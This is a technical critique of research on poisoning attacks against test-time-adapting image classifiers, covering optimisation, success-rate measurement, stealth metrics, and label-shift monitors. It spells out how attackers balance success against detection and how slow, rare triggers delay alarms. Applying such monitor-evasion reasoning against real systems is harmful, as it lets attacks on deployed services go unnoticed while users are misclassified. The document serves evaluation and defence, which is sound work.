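Here $u$ is the unit vector pointing from the direction of $a$ towards the direction of $c$, and $\kappa$ is a setting. This squashes the round region into an ellipsoid that gets narrower along $u$ the more the gradients differ. In the example, with $\kappa=10$, which Nguyen and Nguyen use for both CIFAR sets, $\lambda$ is 16 and the permitted movement along $u$ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12.

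Solving the example for each shape gives the following directions. Negative figures mean that the loss rises.

| Choice of direction | $d$ | Fall in attack loss, per unit of $\eta$ | Fall in stealth loss, per unit of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack gradient alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the gradients | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Round trust region | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Ellipsoidal trust region | (1.15, 0.43) | 1.15 | −0.35 |

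Both trust regions favour the attack and let the stealth loss rise. The ellipsoid makes faster progress on the attack than the attack gradient alone, partly because its step is longer, and it raises the stealth loss about half as much for the same progress. The round region raises the stealth loss even less, but sacrifices more progress on the attack.

Taking account of stealth can increase the attack component because a narrow ellipsoid steers the attacker's limited movement towards a direction that helps both losses. In the plane of the two gradients, this is the direction that the ellipsoid leaves unpenalised, and it lies midway between the gradients, at $(0.45,\,0.89)$ in the example. Nguyen and Nguyen describe the unpenalised directions as ones that follow $a$, which isn't quite right.

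For ImageNet-C, however, Nguyen and Nguyen set $\kappa$ to 0.01, so $\lambda$ can't exceed 0.02 and the region is at most 1% narrower along $u$ than a round one. The ImageNet-C results are therefore evidence for centring the trust region on the attack gradient, but they provide almost no evidence about the ellipsoidal shape.

### What the descent theorem proves

The theorem guarantees progress for a single step. It assumes that the attack loss is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and that $\gamma$ is below 1. Let $\xi$ be the distance between $d$ and $a$ as a fraction of the round region's radius. It lies between $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$ and 1. With step size $\eta=(1-\gamma\xi)/\big(L(1+\gamma\xi)^2\big)$,

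$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta-\eta d)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta)-\frac{(1-\gamma\xi)^2}{2L(1+\gamma\xi)^2}\,\lVert a\rVert_2^2 .$$

Because the direction stays near the attack gradient $a$, it keeps at least a fraction $1-\gamma\xi$ of $a$ and is at most $1+\gamma\xi$ times as long. The proof combines these two bounds with smoothness, which limits how far the step can overshoot. With $\gamma=0.5$, the guaranteed fall is at least a ninth of what the same argument guarantees for following $a$ alone. A smaller $\xi$ improves the guarantee, and the ellipsoid allows $\xi$ to be smaller.

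Nguyen and Nguyen claim "theoretical guarantees of monotonic attack improvement", but their theorem is weaker. It compares the loss before and after one step on the same batch, whereas each round of the experiments draws a new random batch, so a step that helps on one batch may hurt on the next. The step size in the theorem depends on $L$, which is unknown for these networks, and the experiments use $\eta=1$. Networks that set negative values to zero also aren't strictly smooth. The theorem doesn't limit how much the stealth loss may rise, and it doesn't cover the model's behaviour after it has adapted.

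It also covers the step only before projection, which cuts each pixel change back to the budget of 16/255. Projection can remove the useful part of a step. In the example, suppose the first coordinate of the perturbation has already reached its limit. The projected step then moves only along the second coordinate, where the attack gradient is zero, so the attack makes no progress. With a slightly different gradient, the attack loss could rise.

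Nguyen and Nguyen therefore derive a second condition that guarantees a projected step still lowers the attack loss. Roughly, the part of the step left after projection has to be long enough compared with the distance between $d$ and $a$. In their experiments, between 3.2% and 3.4% of projected steps didn't lower the attack loss, and discarding those steps changed the final success rate by less than 0.4 points. For these experiments, those measurements are stronger evidence that projection does little harm than the theorem is.

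### An attack that leaves out the adaptation step

Nguyen and Nguyen describe their method as meta-learning that simulates adaptation. Meta-learning usually means optimising something through a learning process, but their algorithm never updates the model. It calculates every loss and gradient on the original parameters, and simulates adaptation only by computing the normalisation statistics from the batch. The perturbations are therefore designed to work through shared normalisation, and any help from the parameter update at deployment is a side effect.

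DIA also leaves the adaptation step out of the attacker's calculation. Wu and colleagues found that including it took about ten times as long and mostly changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. But their models took one small step per batch. With a step five times larger, DIA's success rate against TENT on ImageNet-C, with five malicious images in a batch of 200, fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. Taking five steps instead of one reduced it to 58.1%. With 20 malicious images, the attack still succeeded every time. Larger updates can thus disrupt an attack that ignores them, at least when the attacker has few images. The larger step size also lowered the models' accuracy without an attack by about four points.

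No similar test exists for the triggered attack. All five methods in Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments combine shared normalisation with parameter updates. The most direct test would be to run the attack against TeBN, which never changes a parameter. If the success rate stayed near the 90% that Nguyen and Nguyen report for several methods on CIFAR-10-C, shared normalisation would be enough to explain the attack.

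One of their results suggests that normalisation may not fully explain the attack's success. Against CoTTA, the success rate fell to about 13%, and Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to CoTTA's moving average of the weights. But averaging the weights does not protect the batch statistics. Either the parameter update contributes more than one would expect from the algorithm, or some other part of CoTTA blocks the attack.

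### Models without batch normalisation

Nguyen and Nguyen test only adaptation methods that work through batch normalisation, on two sizes of ResNet. Many current image models have no batch normalisation. As *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) notes, transformers typically use layer or group normalisation, which compute their statistics within each image.

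Before any parameter update, a support image does not affect the model's predictions for other images, so both gradients with respect to the perturbations are exactly zero. The algorithm starts with perturbations of zero and falls back on the attack gradient when a gradient vanishes, so it would finish all 500 rounds without changing a pixel.

An attacker could still try to work through the parameter update. Wu and colleagues note that their own attack has to include the adaptation step when a model lacks batch normalisation. For a plain entropy-lowering step of size $\alpha$ from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the effect of a support image's perturbation on the attack loss would be

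$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta')}{\partial \delta_j} = -\frac{\alpha}{m}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta')\big)^{\!\top}\, \frac{\partial^2 H(x_j+\delta_j;\,\theta)}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta_j}.$$

This influence is proportional to the size of the adaptation step, which operators usually keep small. The attacker would also have to guess the adaptation method, because the formula depends on the loss that the method minimises, and under the threat model the attacker doesn't know which method the service uses.

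*Adapt in the Wild* also reports that models with group or layer normalisation are more stable, but the tests used difficult data without an attacker, so they don't show that such models resist attacks. The offline backdoor gives some reason for caution. On OfficeHome with SHOT, Sheng and colleagues' blended trigger succeeded 48.4% of the time on average on ViT-Base, a transformer, compared with 80.8% on ResNet-50. Unlabelled data can therefore plant a trigger in a transformer's parameters, given enough training. An attacker on TTA would have to build up a similar effect through many small updates before the operator resets the model.

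## Measuring whether the attack succeeded

Most papers on attacks against adaptive classifiers report an "attack success rate", but the definition varies. A rate of 60% can mean that the model gave six out of ten target images the wrong label the attacker chose. It can also mean that the model misclassified 60% of everyone's images, which may be no worse than its error rate without an attack.

### What each paper counts

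DIA's single-image attack has one target image per batch, and its success rate is the share of those images that get the attacker's chosen label. The precision of that rate therefore depends on the number of batches. Wu and colleagues used 375 on ImageNet-C, 25 for each of the 15 corruptions. Their rates for malicious images disguised with snow or fog are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per test. A result of 17 hits in 25, or 68%, is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 83%, so those tests can't distinguish between adaptation methods.

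Su and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the error rate on benign images. By this measure, an attacker who does nothing succeeds 18% of the time on CIFAR-10-C and 60% of the time on ImageNet-C, averaged over the adaptation methods they tested. The measure can also count an intervention that helps the model as a moderately successful attack. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error rate of 60.3% with no attack. When Su and colleagues tried Adversarial Poisoning, a method borrowed from research on poisoned training data, the error rate fell to 33.9%. That counts as a 33.9% success rate, although the model's errors fell by nearly half.

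Nguyen and Nguyen count the share of marked images that get the target label. The matching measure for a class-wise attack is the share of the source class that gets it. In the notation used earlier, where $f_1(x)$ is the answer under attack, $t$ the target label and $s$ the source class,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\big|\{x \in T_{\text{trigger}} : y(x)\neq t,\ f_1(x)=t\}\big|}{\big|\{x \in T_{\text{trigger}} : y(x)\neq t\}\big|}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{class}} = \frac{\big|\{x \in U : y(x)=s,\ f_1(x)=t\}\big|}{\big|\{x \in U : y(x)=s\}\big|}.$$

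### A worked count

The earlier batch of road signs includes 160 photographs from people other than the attacker. In this example, 13 of them show real "speed limit 80" signs, one of which has a sticker. The table gives invented counts of how many photographs in each group the model labels "speed limit 80".

| Photographs | Number | No attack | Class-wise attack | Sample-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
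| Stop signs with the sticker | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop signs without it | 17 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Other signs with the sticker | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Other signs without it | 123 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Real "speed limit 80" with the sticker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real "speed limit 80" without it | 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

The class-wise attack succeeds on 16 of the 20 stop signs (80%), compared with one (5%) when nobody attacks. The sample-wise attack succeeds on six of the seven stickered signs that aren't really "speed limit 80" (86%), compared with none when nobody attacks. Each attack does much worse by the other's measure, with the class-wise attack succeeding on four of the seven stickered signs (57%) and the sample-wise attack on five of the 20 stop signs (25%).

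Including the stickered sign that really is an 80 sign would raise the sample-wise rate only slightly, to seven in eight, but it would also produce a success rate of 13% with no attack. Nguyen and Nguyen report no-attack rates of about 3% on CIFAR-10-C, which suggests that they left out images already in the target class. If a tenth of the marked images had belonged to that class, and the model had classified 74% of those correctly, those images alone would have added about seven percentage points to the no-attack rate.

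The no-attack run should keep everything except the attack. For a triggered attack, that means leaving the sticker on the victims' signs and including the attacker's images in the batch without the malicious changes. A tester should also remove the sticker while keeping the malicious images. If the same signs are still classified as "speed limit 80", the attack works but doesn't depend on the trigger.

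Neither success rate reveals what happened to everyone else, so a tester should report spillover beside it:

$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\big|\{x \in U\setminus T : f_1(x)\neq f_0(x)\}\big|}{|U\setminus T|},$$

where $T$ is the set of targets and $f_0(x)$ the answer without the attack. This counts every changed answer, including changes that the table above would miss, such as a yield sign that becomes "no entry". If the sample-wise attack changed 19 of the 152 answers on unmarked photographs, spillover would be 12.5%, even though the number labelled "speed limit 80" rose by only seven.

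Seven eligible signs are far too few for a real test, since each one changes the success rate by 14 percentage points. A tester would pool many batches and also report the rate for each class, because an overall rate of 86% could come from a trigger that works on every sign except those of one class.

### How often the triggered attack worked

The table gives the results of Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments, in which the attacker supplied half of each batch of 200. The ranges span the results for the adaptation methods TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO.

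| Dataset and network | No attack | Wave trigger | Patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-32 | 3–4% | 90–96% | 79–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-32 | under 1% | 67–81% | 88–93% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | about 0.1% or less | 95–97% | 88–92% |

These rates are far enough above the no-attack rates to leave little doubt that the malicious images caused the change. The wave trigger did better on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and the patch did better on CIFAR-100-C. On both CIFAR sets, with both triggers, TENT had the lowest rate and SAR the highest, 5 to 15 points apart.

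The success rates don't establish that the attack was selective. With TENT and the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on unmarked images fell from 74.3% to 42.9%, so at least 31% of those images must have gone from a correct label to a wrong one. The spillover could be higher, because a change from one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy. By Su and colleagues' definition, the same attack would have a "success rate" of 57%, compared with 26% without an attack.

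The damage is partly a matter of how hard the attacker pushes. Nguyen and Nguyen ran the attack with several ways of combining the attack and stealth losses. These are the results for TENT, again on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger:

| How the attacker chooses each step | Marked images given the target label | Accuracy on unmarked images | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9% | 74.3% | 38.6 |
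| Attack loss alone | 99.3% | 32.2% | 65.7 |
| Ellipsoidal trust region | 89.6% | 42.9% | 66.3 |
| Round trust region | 82.5% | 49.7% | 66.1 |
| Sum of the two losses | 50.0% | 64.1% | 57.1 |

Every gain in attack success comes with a loss of accuracy for other people. Moving from the round region to the ellipsoid raises success by seven points and lowers accuracy by seven points. An attacker may well prefer the ellipsoid, but it isn't clearly a better attack.

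Nguyen and Nguyen use the average in the last column as an overall score, but it is misleading. A model that gave every image the target label would score 100% on marked images and about 10% on the rest, for an average of 55%. That is higher than the 49% scored by PCGrad, one of the standard methods for conflicting objectives that they tried. On ImageNet-C, the same kind of model would average 50% and beat their adapted version of RTTDP in all ten tests.

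### Are the baselines a fair comparison?

Nguyen and Nguyen compare their attack with RTTDP and FCA, both as published and refitted to the triggered task. To refit them, they put each attack's loss function into the rehearsal procedure described earlier. The table gives the share of marked images to which the classifier assigned the target label, across both triggers and all five adaptation methods.

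| Dataset | RTTDP as published | RTTDP refitted | FCA as published | FCA refitted | Triggered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 7–9% | 23–61% | 5–7% | 50–63% | 79–96% |
| CIFAR-100-C | under 1% | 30–78% | under 1% | 44–81% | 67–93% |
| ImageNet-C | 0% | 21–54% | 0% | 72–96% | 88–97% |

The low published scores are about what one would expect from attacks that don't aim at a particular label. If an attack makes the model misclassify half of all images and the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, then with ten classes each wrong label gets a ninth of the mistakes, or 5.6% of the images. With 1,000 classes, the share falls to 0.05%. RTTDP and the FCA of Rifat and colleagues were designed for a different goal, and both did well at it against TENT.

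The refitted versions are a better comparison, but it isn't clear exactly what they are. Nguyen and Nguyen write that they kept the original loss formulations. But FCA's loss contains no target label, so it can't by itself steer marked images towards a label the attacker chose. The label must have entered through some other part of the procedure. They also attribute the baselines' lower scores to not explicitly using information about the trigger, but their appendix describes the refitting as a way for the baselines to learn to affect marked images.

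FCA went from 0% to at least 72% on ImageNet-C once it had a target and could rehearse. Much of the triggered attack's success therefore probably comes from the rehearsal, which all three attacks now share, and less from the new way of balancing the losses.

The refitted attacks also seem to have been tested only on Gaussian noise, while the triggered attack's headline rates average over all 15 corruptions. Nguyen and Nguyen don't mention this difference. With TENT on ImageNet-C, the refitted attacks' four success rates are 32.67%, 49.50%, 84.16% and 92.08%, which match 33, 50, 85 and 93 images out of 101. The rates for the other four adaptation methods fit totals of between 98 and 108 images, and in each case the triggered attack's rates on Gaussian noise alone fit the same total. This inference relies on rounded percentages, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

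On ImageNet-C, the mismatch understates the new attack's lead, because the attack's success rate on Gaussian noise was 97–100%, above its overall average. On the CIFAR sets, every accuracy reported for the refitted attacks is a multiple of 0.02%, which is consistent with testing on 5,000 images, or half of one corruption at one severity. It is unclear which corruption was used, so the mismatch there could overstate or understate the lead.

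The same totals suggest that marked images the model already got wrong were left out. Nine per cent of 2,500 ImageNet-C images would be 225 marked images, but the rates fit about 101 for Gaussian noise and 169 for brightness, a much milder corruption. Leaving those images out is reasonable, since the attacker gains less from changing one wrong answer into another. But a paper should state this rule, because counting all marked images might give a different rate for the same attack.

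### How much the attacker's share matters

The main results depend heavily on the attacker supplying half the batch. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, averaged over the five adaptation methods.

| Attacker's share | Pixel limit | Marked images given the target label | Accuracy on unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16/255 | 92% | 41% |
| 40% | 16/255 | 65% | 63% |
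| 30% | 16/255 | 37% | 71% |
| 20% | 16/255 | 16% | 75% |
| 50% | 8/255 | 78% | 56% |
| 50% | 4/255 | 60% | 63% |
| No attack | – | 3% | 74% |

Cutting the share from 50% to 40% lowers the success rate by 27 points, almost as much as cutting the pixel limit to a quarter. At 20%, the attack no longer lowers other users' accuracy, but it fails about five times in six. No setting in the table makes the attack reliable without lowering other users' accuracy.

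With malicious images making up 20% of the batch, DIA did far better, succeeding on its single target at least 83% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. However, its attacker could see the rest of the batch and change the malicious images' pixels without limit.

In real traffic, the attacker's share would vary from batch to batch. Nguyen and Nguyen tested only fixed shares and left more realistic batching to later work, so the table doesn't show how often the attack would succeed when the share varies.

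The number of victims matters less, at least within the range tested. Raising the share of other people's images that were marked from 6% to 15% increased average success from 88% to 93%. Even at 6%, every batch contained six marked images. If the sticker is rare, a batch will usually contain one or none, and no result covers a batch with only one. Six may make the attack easier than one would, because marked images also help set the batch statistics.

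### Corruption, network and trigger

The attack succeeds more often when image quality is worse. From the mildest severity to the harshest, average success rose from 78% to 90% with the patch on CIFAR-10-C, and from 63% to 83% with the wave on CIFAR-100-C. Success also varied with the type of corruption. With the wave on CIFAR-100-C, it was 45–57% on brightened images and 76–90% on images with altered contrast. None of these tests measured the attack's success on clean images.

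The choice of network matters more than Nguyen and Nguyen suggest when they describe success as consistently high on both ResNet-32 and ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, average success fell from 92% on ResNet-32 to 60% on ResNet-50. With the patch, it fell from 84% to 54%, and EATA's rate was only 37%. On ImageNet-C, average success on the two networks differed by less than three percentage points. Wu and colleagues had suggested that networks with more batch normalisation layers are easier to attack. The CIFAR results suggest the opposite, since ResNet-50 has more of these layers than ResNet-32, although the two networks also differ in many other ways.

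The ResNet-32 used for the main CIFAR-10-C results was also a weak classifier. Its accuracy, averaged over all severities, was 21% without adaptation and 74% with TENT. The network that Wang and colleagues used to introduce TENT reached 59% without adaptation and 86% with it, even at the highest severity. An attack may more easily change the predictions of a model that classifies images by narrow margins, so a tester should repeat the attack on the deployed network before relying on a 90% success rate.

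The wave and the patch are both visible triggers. Nguyen and Nguyen leave imperceptible triggers to later work, so it is unknown how well the attack would work with them. A subtler trigger may change the network's features less, which would leave less for the shared statistics to amplify.

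## Measuring whether the attack would be noticed

An operator who notices an attack can reset the model, switch off adaptation or block the attacker's account. The harm an attack does therefore depends on how long it can run unnoticed. Some papers measure stealth by the model's accuracy on untargeted images, which requires true labels, while others use statistics of the model's outputs that can be computed without labels.

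### Accuracy on other people's images

Wu and colleagues took the first approach when they tested the version of DIA designed to also keep other images correctly classified. They used CIFAR-10-C and TeBN, with 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. The target image got the chosen label 93% of the time when the attacker ignored the other images, and more than 75% of the time when the attacker gave them a small weight ($\omega = 0.1$). With that weight, accuracy on the other benign images was only about 2 percentage points lower than with no attack, which is about three more errors among the 159 such images in each batch.

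By this measure, the triggered attack is easy to notice, since it lowered TENT's accuracy on unmarked images by about 31 points in the CIFAR-10-C experiments described earlier. This result isn't directly comparable with DIA's, because DIA's attacker had much more access and had to redirect only one image per batch, while the triggered attack had to redirect nine.

Accuracy can also understate spillover. A net loss of three correct answers could mean that ten answers became wrong and seven became right.

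Nguyen and Nguyen argue that an operator can't monitor accuracy at all, because nobody has labelled the incoming images, and that a fall in accuracy may look like an unusually difficult batch. This is true while the model is running, but the operator can label a few images afterwards. TENT would normally classify about 22 of 30 unmarked images correctly, give or take two or three, but only about 13 under the attack. An afternoon's labelling could therefore reveal a drop this large if the sample came from attacked batches. If only one batch in 100 were attacked, a random sample of 30 images would usually contain none from the attacked batch.

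### Three measures that need no labels

Without labels, an operator can watch only the model's inputs and outputs. Nguyen and Nguyen use three measures of how much the attack changes the outputs.

The first is the divergence of the predicted-label distribution. If label $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the answers without the attack and $q_c$ with it, then

$$D = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The measure is zero when every label is as common as before the attack, and it rises when the attack makes some labels more common and others rarer. Like any measure based on label totals, it misses changes that cancel out.

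The second measure is entropy distribution drift (EDD), which compares the entropies of the model's predictions under attack with those under ordinary adaptation. It can reveal changes that leave every label the same. Suppose the model gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without the attack, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2 with it. The label is still "stop", but the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.05. If this happened to many images, the distribution of entropies would shift without any change in the label counts.

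The third is augmentation disagreement inconsistency (ADI), which measures whether the model's answers agree when an image is slightly altered, for example by flipping or blurring it. Answers that change easily suggest that the images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where an attack may have pushed them. In a model with batch normalisation, the result also depends on which images share a batch with the altered copies, so an evaluator should group images into batches the same way with and without the attack.

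On CIFAR-10-C, the triggered attack produced a label divergence of about 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for FCA. The other two measures show much less benefit from the attacker's efforts at stealth. The revised version of the paper compares the full method with an attack that ignores stealth:

| Attack | Success rate | EDD | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loss alone | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.1 |
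| Full method | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.2 |

Accounting for stealth lowered EDD by about 8% and left ADI almost unchanged. The benefit appears mainly in the label distribution, where the attack loss alone produced pronounced spikes and the full method did not. This is surprising because the stealth loss compares probabilities image by image, which should also keep the entropies close to normal. The simpler round trust region gave a similar divergence, so the ellipsoidal shape isn't responsible for the improvement in the labels.

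The success rates for the attack loss alone conflict between two versions of the paper. In the ablation on TENT described earlier, which comes from the other version, the rate was 99.3%, about ten points above the full method. In the revised ablation, it is below the full method. The full method's rate hasn't changed, since 91.0% is also its average over TENT, RPL, EATA and DeYO in the other version. Because stealth lowers the attack's success in one version and seems to raise it in the other, neither ablation is good evidence of how stealth affects success until someone reruns the experiment.

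RTTDP, refitted to the triggered task, was harder to notice than the triggered attack but much weaker. An attack can be hard to notice because it does very little, so an evaluator should compare stealth at similar success rates. With the wave trigger on CIFAR-10-C, refitted RTTDP succeeded 28% of the time on average, and the model's accuracy on unmarked images was 51%. With the pixel limit cut to a quarter of RTTDP's, the triggered attack succeeded 60% of the time and accuracy was 63%. The triggered attack was more successful and less damaging in this comparison, although the two tests may have used different corruptions.

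### Which images the scores count

Nguyen and Nguyen compute EDD and ADI on the images that the attack isn't meant to change, which suits their definition of a sample-wise attack. But an operator doesn't know which images carry the trigger or come from the attacker, so a real monitor would have to include every image.

Including the attacker's images could change the result considerably. They make up half the batch in the main experiments, and the model is more confident about them than about ordinary images, so the entropies of the whole batch might drift much further than those of the untargeted images.

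Nguyen and Nguyen don't state which images they count for the label divergence. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the target label normally makes up 10% of answers, and the attack raises the share of marked images given that label from 3% to 90% without changing any other answer. The marked images are 9% of other people's images and 4.5% of the whole batch.

| Images counted | Target label's share under attack | Divergence |
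|---|---|---|
| Unmarked images from other users | 10% | 0 |
| All images from other users | 17.8% | 0.028 |
| Whole batch, including the attacker's images | 13.9% | 0.008 |

The reported divergence of 0.006 would fit a count of the whole batch, or a count of unmarked images with some spillover. It's hard to reconcile with a count of all other users' images, because the number of unmarked images with the target label would then have to fall by about two-fifths. At that divergence, the target label can make up at most about 13.5% of answers, and successfully attacked images would account for 8.1 percentage points of that.

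If the figure covers only unmarked images, it measures side effects, and an operator would see a larger spike. If it covers the whole batch, the attacker's own images are diluting the spike. Because the attacker controls part of the total by choosing which classes to submit, an operator who can separate traffic by account should count labels for each account as well as for the whole batch.

### When a trigger is easier to notice than a class-wise attack

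Nguyen and Nguyen expect a triggered attack to be harder to notice than a class-wise one. An idealised example shows that whether they are right depends on the number of classes and how common the trigger is.

Suppose the model normally classifies correctly all 200 images in a sample from users other than the attacker, divided equally among the classes. A class-wise attack makes the model assign the target label to every image in the source class. A triggered attack does the same to the 5% of images that carry the trigger, which come equally from all classes. Neither attack changes the model's other predictions.

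With ten classes, each label normally appears 20 times. The class-wise attack adds the source class's 20 images to the target label, which then appears 40 times. The triggered attack affects ten images, one of which already belongs to the target class, so the target label appears 29 times. With 100 classes, each label normally appears twice. The class-wise attack adds two images to the target label, while the triggered attack adds almost ten.

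| Classes | Attack | Target label's count | Excess, in standard deviations | Label divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Class-wise | 20 → 40 | 4.7 | 0.139 |
| 10 | Triggered | 20 → 29 | 2.1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | Class-wise | 2 → 4 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 100 | Triggered | 2 → 11.9 | 7.0 | 0.058 |

The standard deviation here is how much the target label's count normally varies by chance between sets of 200 images. The class-wise attack is much easier to notice than the triggered attack when there are ten classes, and the reverse is true when there are 100.

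For $C$ equally common classes, $n$ images and a share $r$ carrying the trigger, the excess in standard deviations is

$$z_{\text{class}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{C-1}}, \qquad z_{\text{trigger}} = r\sqrt{n\,(C-1)}.$$

The triggered attack causes the larger spike in the target label when $r > 1/(C-1)$. If 5% of images carry the trigger, this happens with more than 21 classes. Label divergence doesn't become larger for the triggered attack until there are 42 classes, because it also counts the source class disappearing from the predictions. When classes aren't equally common, the triggered attack adds more to the target label if $r(1-\pi_t) > \pi_s$, where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the normal shares of the source and target labels. A class-wise attack on a rare class can therefore be very hard to notice.

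The advantage that Nguyen and Nguyen claim should therefore be clearest on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000, their settings put nine marked images among 100 from other users. If the attack succeeded on all nine, a label that would normally appear once in ten such batches would appear nine times in one. An operator who counted labels separately for other users' accounts would almost certainly notice this.

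### How quickly the evidence builds up

Both formulas contain $\sqrt{n}$, so an excess that looks like chance in one batch can become obvious over several. With ten classes and a trigger on 5% of inputs, the excess is 2.1 standard deviations in one batch of 200. Over ten batches, the target label appears 290 times instead of 200, an excess of 6.7 standard deviations.

A rare trigger takes much longer to detect. The table shows how many images an operator with ten equally common classes would need before the excess reached four standard deviations, a strict threshold for an alarm.

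| Share of images with the trigger | Images before the alarm | Marked images among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 711 | 36 |
| 1% | about 17,800 | 178 |
| 0.1% | about 1.8 million | 1,778 |

The last column may matter most to the people affected. If the attacker cuts the share of marked images to a fifth, the alarm takes 25 times as long to go off, so five times as many marked images pass through first. The slower attack does more total harm before anyone notices. With 100 classes, the operator would need about one-eleventh as many images to notice the attack.

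Random variation alone can also produce divergences close to or larger than those reported. Nguyen and Nguyen compare the model's outputs with a no-attack baseline, but an operator has no attack-free copy of the same traffic and must compare outputs on new images with outputs on older ones. Even with no attack, the divergence between the class proportions in a sample of $n$ answers and the long-run proportions averages about $(C-1)/(2n)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 200 images and ten classes, that is 0.0225, almost four times the 0.006 reported for the triggered attack and not far below the figure for FCA.

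Either attack could go unnoticed in a single batch. As batches accumulate, the random part of the divergence shrinks, but the attack's effect remains. At the 5% significance level, a standard test for a change in label proportions would need about 280 images for a divergence of 0.03 to reach its threshold and about 1,400 for one of 0.006. The test would therefore flag the larger divergence in the second batch and the smaller one around the seventh.

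These calculations assume that the operator knows the true class proportions, which is rarely the case. If the operator estimates them from an earlier sample of the same size, the excess of 6.7 standard deviations falls to 4.7. A bigger problem is that real proportions change. If genuine "speed limit 80" signs make up anywhere from 8% to 12% of traffic depending on the road, an attack that adds one percentage point will look like normal variation however many images the operator collects. Images also arrive in runs, since a car on a motorway may photograph the same kind of sign many times, and this makes counts vary more than these formulas predict.

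### Tests for a change in the label mix

Nguyen and Nguyen cite two papers on detecting changes in data to justify monitoring the labels. Both papers provide useful tests, but the tests were not designed for an attacker or for a model that keeps changing.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, ask how to detect a change in the frequencies of the true classes without labels for the new data. In their example, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays finds it in about 0.1% of patients for months, then in 5% in January. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from a change in the patients.

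They assume that each class looks the same as before, so that only the frequencies change. A fixed model then makes the same kinds of mistakes as before, and the share of answers with label $\hat y$ is

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the new frequency of class $y$ and $p(\hat y \mid y)$ is how often the model gives that class the label $\hat y$. If the table of these probabilities is invertible, meaning that the model responds to each class in a distinct way, the mix of answers changes if and only if the mix of true classes does. An operator can therefore test the answers instead of the images, which is much easier. In experiments on handwritten digits, the test was nearly as sensitive as one that used the true labels.

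Both assumptions fail for an adaptive classifier. Fog changes how each class looks, and adaptation changes $p(\hat y \mid y)$. A rise in "speed limit 80" predictions could come from a new road, ordinary adaptation or an attack, and the test can't distinguish these causes. It would probably detect a class-wise attack on a common class or a frequent trigger, but without identifying it as an attack.

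Lipton and colleagues also use the estimated frequencies to correct the model, but here an automatic correction could reinforce the attack. In the ten-class example, the triggered attack raises the target label's share from 10% to 14.5%. The method would estimate that the class had become 1.45 times as common, and retraining on that estimate would make the model more likely to predict it.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares many ways of detecting that new data differs from old. One applies a chi-squared test to the predicted labels. Another tests each class's predicted probability separately, using the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, and adjusts the threshold for the number of classes. Tests on a trained classifier's outputs worked best across the changes studied. Testing the probabilities could reveal an attack that makes the model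 more or less certain without changing many labels, much as EDD does.

In the idealised example, the attack that the chi-squared test is more likely to catch depends on the number of classes. With ten classes and a large reference sample, the statistic averages 9 without an attack, and the alarm threshold is 16.9. In one set of 200 images, the class-wise attack raises the average to 49, which the test should catch easily. The triggered attack raises it only to 13.5, which the test would often miss. With 100 classes, the average is 99 without an attack, and the threshold is about 123. The class-wise attack raises the average only to 103, below the threshold, while the triggered attack raises it to 148, above it.

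Rabanser and colleagues say that their approach isn't a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different images produce the same output, so an attacker can change the images a great deal without changing the outputs. They also warn that data changes all the time, often harmlessly, so a test that detects every change will raise many needless alarms.

"Failing Loudly: An Empirical Study of Methods for Detecting Dataset Shift" proposes a way to check whether a detected change is harmful, which could help an operator investigate an alarm. The operator trains a second classifier to distinguish old data from new, then has someone label the images that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model gets those images wrong, the change is probably harmful. On an attacked service, they might include images with the trigger or the attacker's perturbations. The old data should come from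 recent traffic under similar conditions, because otherwise the second classifier may just learn to recognise a difference in conditions, such as fog.

### Monitors for a model that keeps adapting

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed for models that use TTA. It estimates whether the model's average error rate since deployment has risen too far above its error rate on the original kind of data. The monitor needs labelled images of that original kind (1,000 in the experiments) but no labels for the incoming traffic.

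The monitor uses the model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of its top answer. An answer counts as uncertain if this exceeds a threshold. For classification error, the method rests on the bound

$$\text{average error rate so far} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{uncertain}) \;-\; P_0(\text{uncertain but right}),$$

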